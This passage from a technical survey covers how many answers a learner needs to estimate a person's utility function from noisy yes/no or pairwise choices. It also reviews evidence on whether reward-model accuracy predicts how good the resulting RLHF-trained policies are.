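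In their Theorem 8, one option in every pair is better on every feature. Suppose one planner cares only about expected use, with weights (1, 0), and another only about ease of upkeep, with weights (0, 1). If every question pairs a project with one that is worse on both counts, the two planners give identical answers, and a learner that picks any allowed weights will predict all of them correctly. But the two weight vectors are √2 apart, so any guess is at least √2/2 from one of them. So for at least one planner, the squared error is 1/2 or more at least half the time, no matter how many answers the learner collects. The perfect heart-attack test caused the same problem for a single trade-off.

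Theorem 8 assumes error-free answers, but noise can make the utility function easier to learn if the learner knows the formula for the noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy choices, the chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference in utility. Suppose one project is ahead by 0.6 on use and 0.2 on upkeep. A planner who cares only about use chooses it 65 percent of the time, and one who cares only about upkeep chooses it 55 percent of the time. Both usually pick the same project, but the learner can infer their weights from how often each picks it.

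Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved that a passive learner can recover linear weights from such answers, and Ge and colleagues extended the result to a wider family of noise formulas. The error in the weights falls as 1/√n if the feature differences between options vary enough in every direction. If the difference in use always equals the difference in upkeep, for example, the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights. The method also requires the correct noise formula, because the learner uses it to turn each frequency into a difference in utility.

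Ge and colleagues prove that prediction can fail too. If the options in every pair are almost equally good, the answers are nearly coin flips, and a learner may need exponentially many of them to learn which option the decision-maker values more. The disagreement rate can then stay high even though every classifier's excess error is close to zero.

### When mistakes differ in cost

All of this assumes that some linear classifier gets the decision-maker's noise-free answers right. If none does, the learner has to accept some mistakes, and it matters which ones.

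*Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three equally common groups of cases and two possible linear classifiers. Each classifier gets one group wrong, so both have an error rate of 1/3. But one loses more utility because its mistakes are more serious, just as misreading a stop sign is worse than misreading a postbox. Data that contain only the right decision for each case are not enough to determine which classifier is better.

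Bhatia and colleagues address this by asking about several cases at once. For example, the learner might ask whether a person would rather have the right decision on the first case and the wrong one on the third, or the other way round. They prove that with error-free answers to questions that combine k cases, the loss from not knowing the costs shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The loss is also proportional to the share of sampled cases that the best available classifier misclassifies, so it is zero if that classifier makes no errors on them. But people find it harder to judge ten decisions together than one, and Bhatia and colleagues do not determine how much less reliable the answers become.

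### Do accurate reward models lead to good decisions?

AI developers face the same conversion problem with reward models. They usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. They then use its scores to choose among the outputs of a language model, called the policy in this setting, or to train it further.

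If every estimated utility is within ε of the true one, choosing the option with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε, because that option may be overrated by ε and the best option underrated by ε. High accuracy does not guarantee a small loss, because accuracy is an average over the test comparisons, while picking the highest score favours options that the model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, similarly argues that the reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will lead to, and that accuracy on existing comparisons does not ensure this.

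Accuracy is still a good predictor of how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling, a common use in which the policy produces N outputs and the reward model picks one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where the model has to find the one correct output among four. They then had each model choose among 16 outputs for every prompt in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen outputs was 0.87.

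Benchmark scores predicted policy performance much less well when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained on the same preference data. Some of the top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

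### Why accuracy is a weaker guide to training

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores and leaves the policy unchanged, while training also uses the size of the differences between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as v to the power −1/3, where v is the variance of the scores across the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher.

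Suppose a policy nearly always produces one of two answers, and the reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.50 and 0.51. The gap is so small that it provides very little training signal. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to train with than one that gets almost every ranking wrong. Developers usually rescale the scores to a common range, but this does not help if the reward model mainly separates outputs that the policy rarely produces. Because policies differ in which outputs they tend to produce, a reward model that works well for one can work poorly for another.

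The effect of a mistake also depends on how it changes the policy's training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give an example in which the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one, training on the true values leads it to produce the mediocre output almost every time, after which it improves very slowly. Scoring the mediocre output at −1 instead of 0.8 is a large error, but it lets training move straight to the best output. Mistakes about outputs that the policy almost never produces have almost no effect.

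The same thing can happen with partial credit. When Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In such cases, rewarding only outputs that followed both instructions could teach it both.

Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how much the language model improved stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A revised accuracy measure that ignored mistakes likely to be harmless usually had a higher correlation, but it was still below 0.4. The main experiments used another reward model to score the "true" quality of the outputs. The pattern was similar when Shang and colleagues used a different reward model for the scoring or had a GPT model compare the outputs,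 though none of these tests used human judges.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases in which the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating, and in five of the eight the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. In another case, more training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2 to 82.3 percent, but the later version produced a worse policy than the earlier one.

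The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A bigger concern is that the ratings came from a larger verdict-only judge in the same model family, which may favor the same kinds of stories as the smaller verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policy trained by the verdict-only judge in 42 of them, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 percent of that policy's stories began with the same line and still received high ratings. These results are good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of stories is a poor way to choose a judge for training. They are only weak evidence that verdict-only judges lead to better writing.

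Some of the low correlations may come from comparing reward models that are too similar. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between judges' accuracy and the performance of the policies they trained was only 0.37 on one benchmark, but the judges' accuracies were all between 73 and 76 percent. Such a narrow range can lower the correlation even for a useful measure. A score that also took the judges' stated reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy correlates much more strongly with performance when the test uses individual users' criteria than it does on other benchmarks, for both best-of-N sampling and PPO training.

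## How many answers are needed if the learner cannot choose?

How many answers a passive learner needs depends on how the answers go wrong and where the inputs lie. The number can grow as slowly as 1/ε or as fast as 1/ε³, and for some collections of inputs no number is enough.

### Answers without errors

Suppose that the decision-maker never makes a mistake and the learner only has to predict the answers. In their Theorem 1, Ge and colleagues show that with d features, a number of answers proportional to

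(d + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough to bring the disagreement rate down to ε, wherever the inputs lie. They take this from a classic result by Anselm Blumer and others on learning linear classifiers.

If a classifier disagrees with the true one on more than a share ε of inputs, each answer rules it out with probability at least ε. It therefore fits all n answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−nε). There are infinitely many wrong classifiers, but flat boundaries can split n inputs into yes and no groups in only about n^d ways. Once nε is well above d·log n + log(1/δ), probably no classifier with error above ε fits all the answers, so the learner can pick any classifier that does. More elaborate methods remove the factor log n.

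If the inputs are spread evenly around the centre, a learner that predicts answers accurately has also learned the direction of the weights accurately. When the learned direction is off by an angle θ, the learner disagrees with the decision-maker on a fraction θ/π of inputs, so finding the direction to within ε takes on the order of d/ε answers. If the threshold b varies from question to question, the learner can also recover the scale and the intercept. The decision-maker says yes when w·x − μ − b ≥ 0, so b acts as one more feature with a known weight of −1.

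### Where 1/ε³ comes from

Chen and colleagues argue in a remark that a passive learner needs Ω(d/ε³) answers when the answers are noisy. They combine a classification result with the conversion from excess error to utility-estimation error.

Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, reviews the classification result. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on n answers has an excess error of at most a constant times

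((d·log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(κ/(2κ−1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. When the chance of a yes passes through 1/2 in a straight line, κ is 2, as it was for a single trade-off. The excess error then falls as n^(−2/3), so an excess error of e costs about d/e^(3/2) answers, ignoring logarithms. For some families of classifiers, no passive method can guarantee a faster rate.

A utility-estimation error of ε requires an excess error of order ε². Putting e = ε² into d/e^(3/2) gives d/ε³.

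In the remark, Chen and colleagues call e the disagreement rate, but it should be the excess error. They make this mistake in both the classification result and the conversion, so their conclusion still follows. Correcting only the conversion would give d/ε^(3/2), which is far too low. In terms of the disagreement rate r, the learner needs about d/r³ answers.

For the planner at b = 2.5, suppose the learner knows the scale and intercept and has to find only the direction. If it picks the direction with the fewest mistakes, it needs about 7.1/θ³ answers to be within θ of the truth 95 percent of the time. Reaching θ = 0.05, which corresponds to a utility-estimation error of 0.1, takes about 57,000 answers. Halving that error takes about 450,000.

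### Does the bound hold when the noise is independent of the input?

The classification result allows a broad class of noise, in which a person's answers may be very reliable on one kind of input and erratic on another, as long as the right answer is always the more likely one. Chen and colleagues assume that the noise has the same distribution for every input, which is a narrower class. A lower bound for the broad class need not hold for the narrow one, because the cases that make learning hard may lie outside the narrow class.

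Econometricians have studied this problem as binary choice since the 1970s. In 1975 Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which picks the weights that predict the most answers correctly. Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019) point out in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* that this is the same as picking the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes.

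Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that the maximum score estimator's error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so it needs on the order of 1/ε³ answers for an error of ε. Their conditions, as restated in *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016), require noise with a median of zero and inputs with a smooth, bounded density, both overall and by direction from the centre. Independent noise can satisfy these conditions, so maximum score is slow even in the narrow class. Another method could still be faster, since the result covers only this estimator.

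In the broad class, where the noise may depend on the input, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that no passive method can guarantee an error in the direction smaller than order (d/n)^(1/3). Guaranteeing an error of ε therefore takes at least order d/ε³ answers, and this bound needs no conversion from excess error. Smoother noise reduces the number somewhat. *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension* (2019) reports that Joel Horowitz showed in 1992 that a smoothed version of maximum score has an error of order n^(−h/(2h+1)), where h measures how smooth the noise density is. The number of answers then grows as 1/ε^(2+1/h), which is 1/ε^2.5 for h = 2 and always faster than 1/ε².

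Independent noise makes the direction much easier to find. Suppose the learner asks about every project at b = 2.5, adds up the feature lists of those that got a yes, and subtracts those that got a no. Because the disc is symmetric and the noise is the same everywhere, deviations to either side cancel on average, and the total points in the direction of the planner's weights. This crude method gets within 0.05 of the right direction 95 percent of the time after about 2,800 answers, compared with 57,000 for counting mistakes. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, compared with eight times for counting mistakes, because this method uses every answer and not just those near the boundary.

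Suppose the planner answers without error when a project's ease of upkeep is further from ordinary than its expected use, and with the usual noise otherwise. The best classifier stays the same, but the total now points 11 degrees too far toward upkeep. The learner would estimate that the planner values upkeep almost 1.5 times as much as use, when the planner values them equally, and more answers would not correct this. A learner that has to allow for such a planner can't rely on answers about projects far from the boundary, which is why it needs so many more answers.

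Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, prove a more general version of the fast result. They replace the count of correct predictions with a smooth score, such as the one used in logistic regression. The error in the direction then shrinks as 1/√n even if the noise does not follow the logistic formula. They require that the chance of a yes depend on the features only through w·x, and that, among inputs with the same w·x, the average of any other weighted sum of the features be proportional to w·x. The planner's disc satisfies the second condition by symmetry. Logistic regression would need about 1,500 answers there.

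Other methods do not need such a condition on the inputs. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, estimated the weights and the noise distribution together and proved that both estimates converge to the true values as the number of answers grows. Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, derived a lower limit on the variance of the estimated weights when the noise distribution is unknown. In 1993 Klein and Spady gave an estimator whose error after n answers is of order 1/√n and which, as Mukherjee and colleagues note, is as efficient as possible in large samples. So for a fixed number of features, Chen and colleagues' own assumption about noise is enough for a passive learner to find the direction to within an error of ε from on the order of 1/ε² answers.

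### Which part stays slow?

Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current status linear regression*, study a passive learner whose thresholds vary at random. This variation lets the learner recover the scale of the utility function as well as its direction. The noise distribution is unknown but does not depend on the input or the threshold.

Their simplest method starts with a guess at the weights and computes b − w·x for each question. It sorts the answers by this number and fits a step curve for the chance of a no, which never falls as b − w·x rises. If the guess is right, the features contain no further information about the answers, so they should not help predict the curve's errors. The method adjusts the weights until the correlation between the features and these errors crosses zero.

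Groeneboom and Hendrickx prove that the error in the weights, including their scale, shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. In their simulations with one feature and a true weight of 0.5, the standard error was about 0.015 after 1,000 answers and 0.003 after 20,000. By their calculation, each answer in this example would have contained four times as much information about the weight if the learner had known the noise distribution. A learner that doesn't know it therefore needs four times as many answers for the same accuracy, but its error still shrinks as 1/√n.

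The intercept is harder to learn. Adding 0.5 to every utility and subtracting 0.5 from every noise value changes none of the answers, so the intercept is defined only once the learner fixes where the noise is centred. Chen and colleagues set the noise's median to zero. To find the intercept, the learner must then find the value of b − w·x at which yes and no are equally likely.

Even a learner that knew the weights would face the same problem as with a single trade-off and noise of unknown shape, so it would need on the order of 1/ε³ answers. The Ω(1/ε³) bound in Chen and colleagues' abstract therefore holds under their assumptions, but because of the intercept rather than the weights. This argument concerns a single unknown number, so it does not support the extra factor of d in their remark.

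Centring the noise at its mean instead removes the difficulty. Groeneboom and Hendrickx prove that the error in the intercept then shrinks as 1/√n. Their estimate of the noise curve still converges slowly, with a typical error of order n^(−1/3), but the mean averages over the whole curve, so errors in different places largely cancel. Symmetric noise has the same mean and median, provided the mean exists, so a learner that may assume symmetry can use the faster method.

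Suppose the learner knows the weights and wants to estimate the intercept to within 0.1. Counting mistakes at b = 2.5 takes about 12,600 answers. Because the planner's noise and the disc are both symmetric, the learner can use the overall share of yes answers instead. An error of 0.1 in the intercept shifts this share by about three percentage points, and about 1,000 answers are enough to measure it that closely.

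The mean also depends on rare, very large errors, which few questions test. *Root-N Consistency of Intercept Estimators in a Binary Response Model* (2017) reports that in a closely related model, the error in the intercept can shrink more slowly than 1/√n when both the noise and the variable corresponding to the threshold can take any value. Restricting how often extreme values occur restores the faster rate, but Chen and colleagues impose no such restriction.

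### Why a known noise formula helps

As noted earlier, a learner that knows the noise formula can turn each frequency into a difference in utility. If a person picks the better of two options with probability p, the difference under Bradley–Terry is

z = log(p/(1 − p)).

By the formula, a person who picks one option 73 percent of the time values it about 1 unit more than the other, and a person who picks it 88 percent of the time values it about 2 units more. Without the formula, a learner could tell that the second difference is larger, but not that it is twice as large. Each difference in value is a weighted sum of the known differences in features, so a learner with enough different comparisons can solve for the weights.

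Measuring one difference to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 2,000 answers if the person picks the better option 73 percent of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Near-certain answers are less useful, so measuring the difference to within 0.1 takes about 20,000 answers if the person picks the better option 98 percent of the time.

In practice the learner doesn't repeat each comparison. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make all the observed answers most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that under Bradley–Terry, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

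C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. They measure the error in a way that counts each direction according to how much the feature differences vary in it, so an error in a direction in which the options never differ counts for nothing. If the differences vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction, the same bound holds for the ordinary distance between the estimated and true weights, with a larger constant. The learner then needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² answers.

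The minimum variation can shrink as d grows, which adds another factor of d to the bound. If every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the difference between two random options has a variance of 1/6 in every direction, regardless of d. But if the inputs are spread evenly over the unit ball and themselves play the role of the differences, the variance in each direction is only 1/(d + 2), so the bound grows as d²/ε². The learner also needs threshold questions to estimate the intercept, because it cancels out in comparisons between two options.

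In their Theorem 7, Ge and colleagues extend the result to any known noise formula F that satisfies

F′(z)² − F″(z)·F(z) ≥ γ

for some positive γ, where F(z) is the chance of choosing an option whose utility is higher by z. This ensures that the likelihood has a sharp enough peak for the data to locate it. They state the condition for all z, though only differences between −1 and 1 can occur in their setting. Bradley–Terry satisfies it there with γ of about 0.014.

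A wrong formula can leave an error that more answers will not remove. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, another standard choice, uses a bell curve. Suppose a person picks the better option 73 percent of the time in one comparison and 98 percent in another. The second difference in utility is 3.9 times the first under Bradley–Terry, but 3.4 times under Thurstone–Mosteller. For 55 and 65 percent, both models give a ratio of about 3.1. The choice of formula therefore matters most when some answers are nearly certain. The choice need not affect the direction if the inputs satisfy the condition of Liu and colleagues.

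### When no number of answers is enough

Theorem 2 of Ge and colleagues, which gives the exponential lower bound for pairs of nearly identical options, applies even if the learner knows the noise formula. It covers any noise whose distribution function is continuous at zero, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. It concerns the disagreement rate, so the learner has to predict what the person truly prefers.

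For a target of ε, Ge and colleagues consider a case where every question is about the same pair, which is so closely matched that the person answers correctly with probability at most 1/2 + e^(−1/ε). They conclude that the number of answers needed grows at least as fast as e^(1/ε). At ε = 0.1, the probability is at most 50.0045 percent and e^(1/ε) is about 22,000. This bound is conservative, because detecting a bias of t takes on the order of 1/t² answers, or nearly 500 million here. For any number of answers fixed in advance, an even closer pair would require more, so no bound can hold for every collection of inputs.

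Theorem 4 shows that prediction becomes feasible when the inputs are well behaved. In any three-dimensional projection, their density must stay above a positive minimum near the centre and below a fixed maximum everywhere. Inputs far from the centre must be exponentially rare, and the inputs must vary equally in every direction. The answers must also, in effect, become reliable fast enough as the difference in utility grows, and Ge and colleagues argue that both standard models meet this requirement. The number of answers and the computing time then grow only as powers of d and 1/ε. The theorem does not give the exact powers, so we cannot compare the number of answers with 1/ε² or 1/ε³. The limit on computing time is useful because Mukherjee and colleagues note that the time needed to compute the maximum score estimator grows faster than any power of d.

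The table lists growth rates for a passive learner, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Where d does not appear, the rate is for a fixed number of features.

| What the learner has to find | Noise | Inputs and thresholds | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, with disagreement rate ε | None | Any | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| True preferences, with disagreement rate ε | Continuous at zero, even if known | Any | No fixed number is enough |
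| True preferences, with disagreement rate ε | Answers become reliable fast enough | Well behaved | A power of d/ε |
| Direction of the weights | May depend on the input | Enough inputs near the boundary | d/ε³ |
| Direction of the weights | May depend on the input, with smoothness h | Enough inputs near the boundary | 1/ε^(2+1/h) |
| Weights, including scale | Independent, unknown shape | Varied thresholds | 1/ε² |
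| Intercept | Independent, unknown shape, median zero | Varied thresholds | 1/ε³ |
| Intercept | Independent, unknown shape, mean zero, limited tails | Thresholds that cover the range of the noise | 1/ε² |
| Weights | Known formula | Feature differences vary in every direction | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

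## How does a learner choose which inputs to ask about?

To ask about inputs near the boundary, a learner must first estimate where the boundary is. Chen and colleagues first find thresholds at which yes and no answers are about equally common. For each threshold, they estimate the boundary roughly, then ask only about inputs in a band around the estimate and narrow the band as the estimate improves.

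### When nearly every answer is the same

The first step addresses a problem shown by an example in Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005). Inputs lie evenly around a circle, and the answers contain no errors. One possible classifier labels every input yes. Each of 1/ε others labels the inputs in one slice no and the rest yes. The slices do not overlap, and each holds a share ε of the inputs. A yes from inside a slice rules out only that slice's classifier, so the learner has to check the slices one at a time, whatever order it chooses. With ε = 0.01 there are 100 slices, and if one of them contains the no answers, the learner has to ask in about 50 for an even chance of finding it. The number of answers needed grows as 1/ε, as it does for a passive learner.

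The problem disappears when both answers are common. The learner asks about random inputs until it has one yes and one no, then bisects along the circle to find the two points where the answer changes. If the rarer answer has share p, the learner needs about 1/p random questions and on the order of log(1/ε) more for the bisection. For p = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, that is a handful of random questions and about 14 bisection questions.

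*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) extends the obstacle to d features. A learner that can look through m inputs needs d/(p·log m) answers, up to further logarithmic factors, so looking through more inputs helps very little unless their number grows exponentially.

Dasgupta also describes how a learner can avoid this problem if a tiny share of the inputs lies somewhere else, where the troublesome classifiers divide inputs evenly between yes and no. A learner that looks through enough inputs to find these can learn from them roughly where the boundary is. A learner that asks threshold questions doesn't need to wait for unusual inputs, because it can change the threshold b. At b = 4.3 only about 6 percent of the planner's answers are yes, while at b = 2.5 half of them are. The weights are the same at every threshold, so the learner can estimate them at any b it chooses.

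Dasgupta's example has no noise, and it is a weaker reason to seek balance when answers are noisy. If answers near the boundary are random, reaching an excess error of e takes on the order of 1/e answers even in the balanced case, so searching for a rare answer adds little to the rate. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proves a general version: when the noise is high enough, all equally complex families of classifiers need about the same number of answers in the worst case. Balance matters more for converting excess error to weights, which, as shown earlier, needs a boundary near the centre.

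### Searching for the balanced threshold

The share of yes answers falls steadily as b rises, so the learner can search for the point where it crosses one half. Chen and colleagues use a trisection search:

1. Start with the range from −B to B, where B is a known limit on the length of the weight vector and the size of the intercept.
2. Pick the two thresholds that divide the range into thirds. Ask about one arriving input at the lower threshold and the next at the upper one, and keep alternating, without skipping.
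3. After each pair of answers, compute an interval for each threshold: the observed share of yes answers, plus or minus √(ln(8n²/δ′)/(2k)). Here k is the number of answers at that threshold since the range last changed, n is the number of pairs since the search began, and δ′ = δ/3.
4. When either interval no longer contains 1/2, shrink the range. If an interval lies above 1/2, drop the bottom third. Otherwise drop the top third.
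5. Stop when the range is no longer than 0.1/√(d − 1). Its two ends are the thresholds b1 and b2.

The learner needs two interior thresholds because a single one might fall exactly on the balanced point, and the learner would then ask forever without reaching a decision. With two, at least one is no less than a sixth of the range away from the balanced point. The n² in the formula widens the intervals slightly as the search goes on, so that the probability that all of them are correct is at least 1 − δ′.

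Suppose B = 3 and δ = 0.05. The first two thresholds are −1 and 1, and the planner says yes almost every time at both. After 26 answers at each threshold, the learner drops everything below −1. Decisions soon require more answers. By the sixth decision, the range typically runs from 2.21 to 3, and the learner asks at 2.47 and 2.74, where 50.8 and 42.8 percent of answers are yes. The learner needs about 2,200 answers at each threshold to conclude that the second share is below half.

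Chen and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that the search uses O(d·log(d/δ)) answers. This number does not depend on ε, so it becomes negligible as ε shrinks, but the hidden constant is large. Narrowing the planner's range to 0.1 would take roughly 700,000 answers. In their simulations, they stopped at 0.5 and set δ′ to 0.1, which reduces the number of answers to about 26,000. The looser setting is sensible with two features, since even at b = 3 the boundary is only a quarter of the way from the centre of the disc to its edge.

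By their Lemma 1, the boundary at the balanced threshold passes within O(1/√d) of the centre. With many features, nearly all inputs lie about that close to any flat surface through the centre, so a boundary much further out would make one answer much more common than the other. The explicit limit is at least 3.03/√(d − 1). With 10 or fewer features, this exceeds the radius of the ball, so the limit doesn't restrict where the boundary lies in the planner's case. That boundary passes exactly through the centre because the disc and the noise are symmetric.

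Chen and colleagues describe the two thresholds as close to μ, but with v(x) = w·x − μ they are close to −μ, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign. The planner's μ is −2.5 and the balanced threshold is +2.5.

### Asking only inside a band

The learner now fits one classifier at b1 and another at b2. For each it follows the same steps, with a target excess error e:

1. Warm-up: set the current target to √e. Ask about every arriving input until there are κ/e answers, and fit a classifier to them.
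2. Halve the current target, and call the new value t. Look at arriving inputs, but ask only about those within a distance c·√t of the latest boundary. Continue until there are κ·d/t answers.
3. Fit a new classifier to the answers from this round alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t is no larger than e.

"Fit" means choosing the classifier that gets the fewest answers wrong, among those with a weight vector of length 1 and an intercept of at most order 1/√d. The number κ grows as d + log(1/δ), plus a very slowly growing term in e, and c is a constant.

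In their simulations, Chen and colleagues started with a target of 0.2 and set c to 1 and κ to d + ln(n), where n is the number of answers. With n = 100,000 and two features, κ is about 13.5. The table shows the first three rounds for the planner at b = 2.39, the lower threshold from a typical search that stops at 0.5. The last column is the standard error of the fitted line's direction if the learner uses logistic regression, as in the simulations.

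| Step | Half-width of the band | Projects inside | Answers | Projects looked at | Typical tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | no band | 100% | 338 | 338 | 3.1° |
| Round 1 | 0.32 | 39% | 271 | 690 | 2.9° |
| Round 2 | 0.22 | 28% | 541 | 1,920 | 2.1° |
| Round 3 | 0.16 | 20% | 1,082 | 5,400 | 1.5° |

Round 1 barely improves on the warm-up because it discards the earlier answers and collects fewer new ones. Each later round doubles the number of answers and reduces the tilt by a factor of about √2. The targets are very conservative. A tilt of 3 degrees gives an excess error of about 0.06 percent, far below the warm-up's target of 20 percent.

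### Why the learner can skip everything else

Suppose the warm-up line is tilted by 5 degrees from the true boundary and shifted 0.04 to one side. For any project on the disc, the signed distances to the two lines then differ by at most 0.087 + 0.04, or about 0.13. A project more than 0.32 from the warm-up line must therefore lie on the same side of both. The two classifiers make the same prediction for it, so the planner's answer cannot favour either.

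The band's width comes from the square-root relation between excess error and the position of the boundary. If the last classifier's excess error is at most 2t, its tilt and shift are each at most a constant times √t. A band of width c·√t is therefore wide enough if c is large enough. If c is too small, the learner may skip the inputs that would have corrected its mistake.

The argument also requires the newly fitted classifier to agree with the best one outside the band, where the learner has no new answers. The pseudocode leaves this condition out. Chen and colleagues assume it in their proof, but their fitting step can choose a line at any angle. Wang and Singh (2016), in *Noise-Adaptive Margin-Based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition*, consider only classifiers within a set angle of the previous one. An implementation should do the same and also limit how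 far the intercept can move.

Skipping inputs far from the boundary does no harm only if the learner compares classifiers by their mistakes. The averaging method in the previous section also learned from answers to those inputs. The band method gives up that information but is more robust, because its proof considers the noise at each input separately and would still hold if the noise varied from input to input within the same limits. In that setting, a passive learner cannot guarantee better than d/ε³.

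### How large each round has to be

With no information about the noise, a learner that doesn't use a band needs on the order of d/t² answers for an excess error of t. The band reduces this number because all remaining excess error comes from inputs inside it. If a share P of inputs falls in the band, the learner can allow an excess error of t/P among them, which takes only d·P²/t² answers. In round 3 of the example, P is 0.2, so the number of answers falls by a factor of 25.

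With d features, P is proportional to √d times the width of the band, so P² is proportional to d·t. The number of answers in a round is therefore on the order of d²/t. Each round takes twice as many answers as the one before, so the last round takes about as many as all the earlier rounds combined.

Lemma 3 of Chen and colleagues adds this up. For large enough d and small enough e, the final excess error is at most e, with the required probability, after

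O(κ·d/e) answers and Õ(κ·√d·exp(d·e)/e^(3/2)) inputs.

The second number is larger because the learner has to wait for inputs that fall in the band, and in the last round only a share of order √(d·e) do.

### From two classifiers to Theorem 1

The difference between the two normalised intercepts gives the scale. The learner multiplies the first classifier's weights by the scale to get w. It multiplies that classifier's intercept by the scale and subtracts b1 to get μ. This formula ignores the second classifier's weights, so averaging the two classifiers' weight directions first would make better use of the answers.

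For a utility-estimation error of ε, Chen and colleagues set the target e proportional to ε²/(d·ln²(1/ε)). The search and the two classifiers may each fail with probability δ/3. Putting this target into Lemma 3 gives their main result, Theorem 1. For small enough ε and large enough d, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true utility for every input in the unit ball, after

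- O(d³·log(d·log(d/ε)/δ)·log²(1/ε)/ε²) answers
- O(d³·log(d·log(d/ε)/δ)·log³(1/ε)/ε³) inputs seen

Ignoring logarithms, that is d³/ε² answers among d³/ε³ inputs.

Three effects each multiply the number of answers needed by a factor of d. A classifier with more features has more unknowns to estimate. The share of inputs in the band grows as √d, and the number of answers depends on the square of this share. Finally, the two thresholds are set only about 1/√d apart, so the learner has to aim for a smaller excess error.

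The power of d is uncertain because Lemma 5 omits the factor of 1/√d mentioned earlier. Restoring it requires wider bands and a smaller target. The rest of the proof then gives d⁴/ε² answers among d⁴/ε³ inputs, with the same dependence on ε as before. The true power of d may well be lower, since the proof is loose in other places. In the simulations, the error at a fixed number of answers grew roughly in proportion to d, which corresponds to d²/ε² answers.

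### Where the assumptions enter

Chen and colleagues assume that the inputs have a density on the unit ball that stays between two fixed multiples of the uniform density, so some inputs lie close to any boundary that passes near the centre. The band therefore always contains inputs, and a tilted line makes detectable mistakes.

The noise must have a median of zero so that the best classifier's line is the boundary itself. Without the lower limit on the noise density, a misplaced line might add almost no excess error. The upper limit stops the answers from changing too abruptly from no to yes, which keeps the balanced boundary near the centre and limits how far a tilt and a shift can offset each other. Both limits scale with the length of the weight vector, so the theorem does not cover a person whose noise is very large relative to the differences in value.

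The learner also needs suitable values for c, κ and the limit on the intercept. They depend on the density limits for the inputs and the noise, which a real learner would not know.

### Fitting a classifier in reasonable time

Choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes is impractical beyond a few features. With 100,000 answers and five features, an exhaustive search would have to compare about 10²⁵ classifiers.

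Chen and colleagues used logistic regression in their simulations instead, dropping the limits on the weights and the intercept and rescaling the weights to length 1 afterwards. Theorem 1 does not cover this version, but it should still work because, in a narrow band, the chance of a yes is nearly a straight-line function of distance from the boundary, whatever the noise formula, and a logistic curve can closely match a short straight line. The band should also reduce the bias that can arise in logistic regression when the noise varies between inputs, because once the line is nearly right, the band extends equally far on both sides of the boundary and the errors on the two sides largely cancel.

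Other researchers have looked for fast methods with guarantees. *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (2021) gives one for boundaries through the centre. It handles answers whose error rate stays below some fixed level under one half (Massart noise), as well as some kinds of noise that reach one half at the boundary. For a range of noise levels described by an exponent α, *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2023) reports the number of answers it needs for an excess error of e as

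d·(1/e)^((2−2α)/(2α−1)), for α above 1/2.

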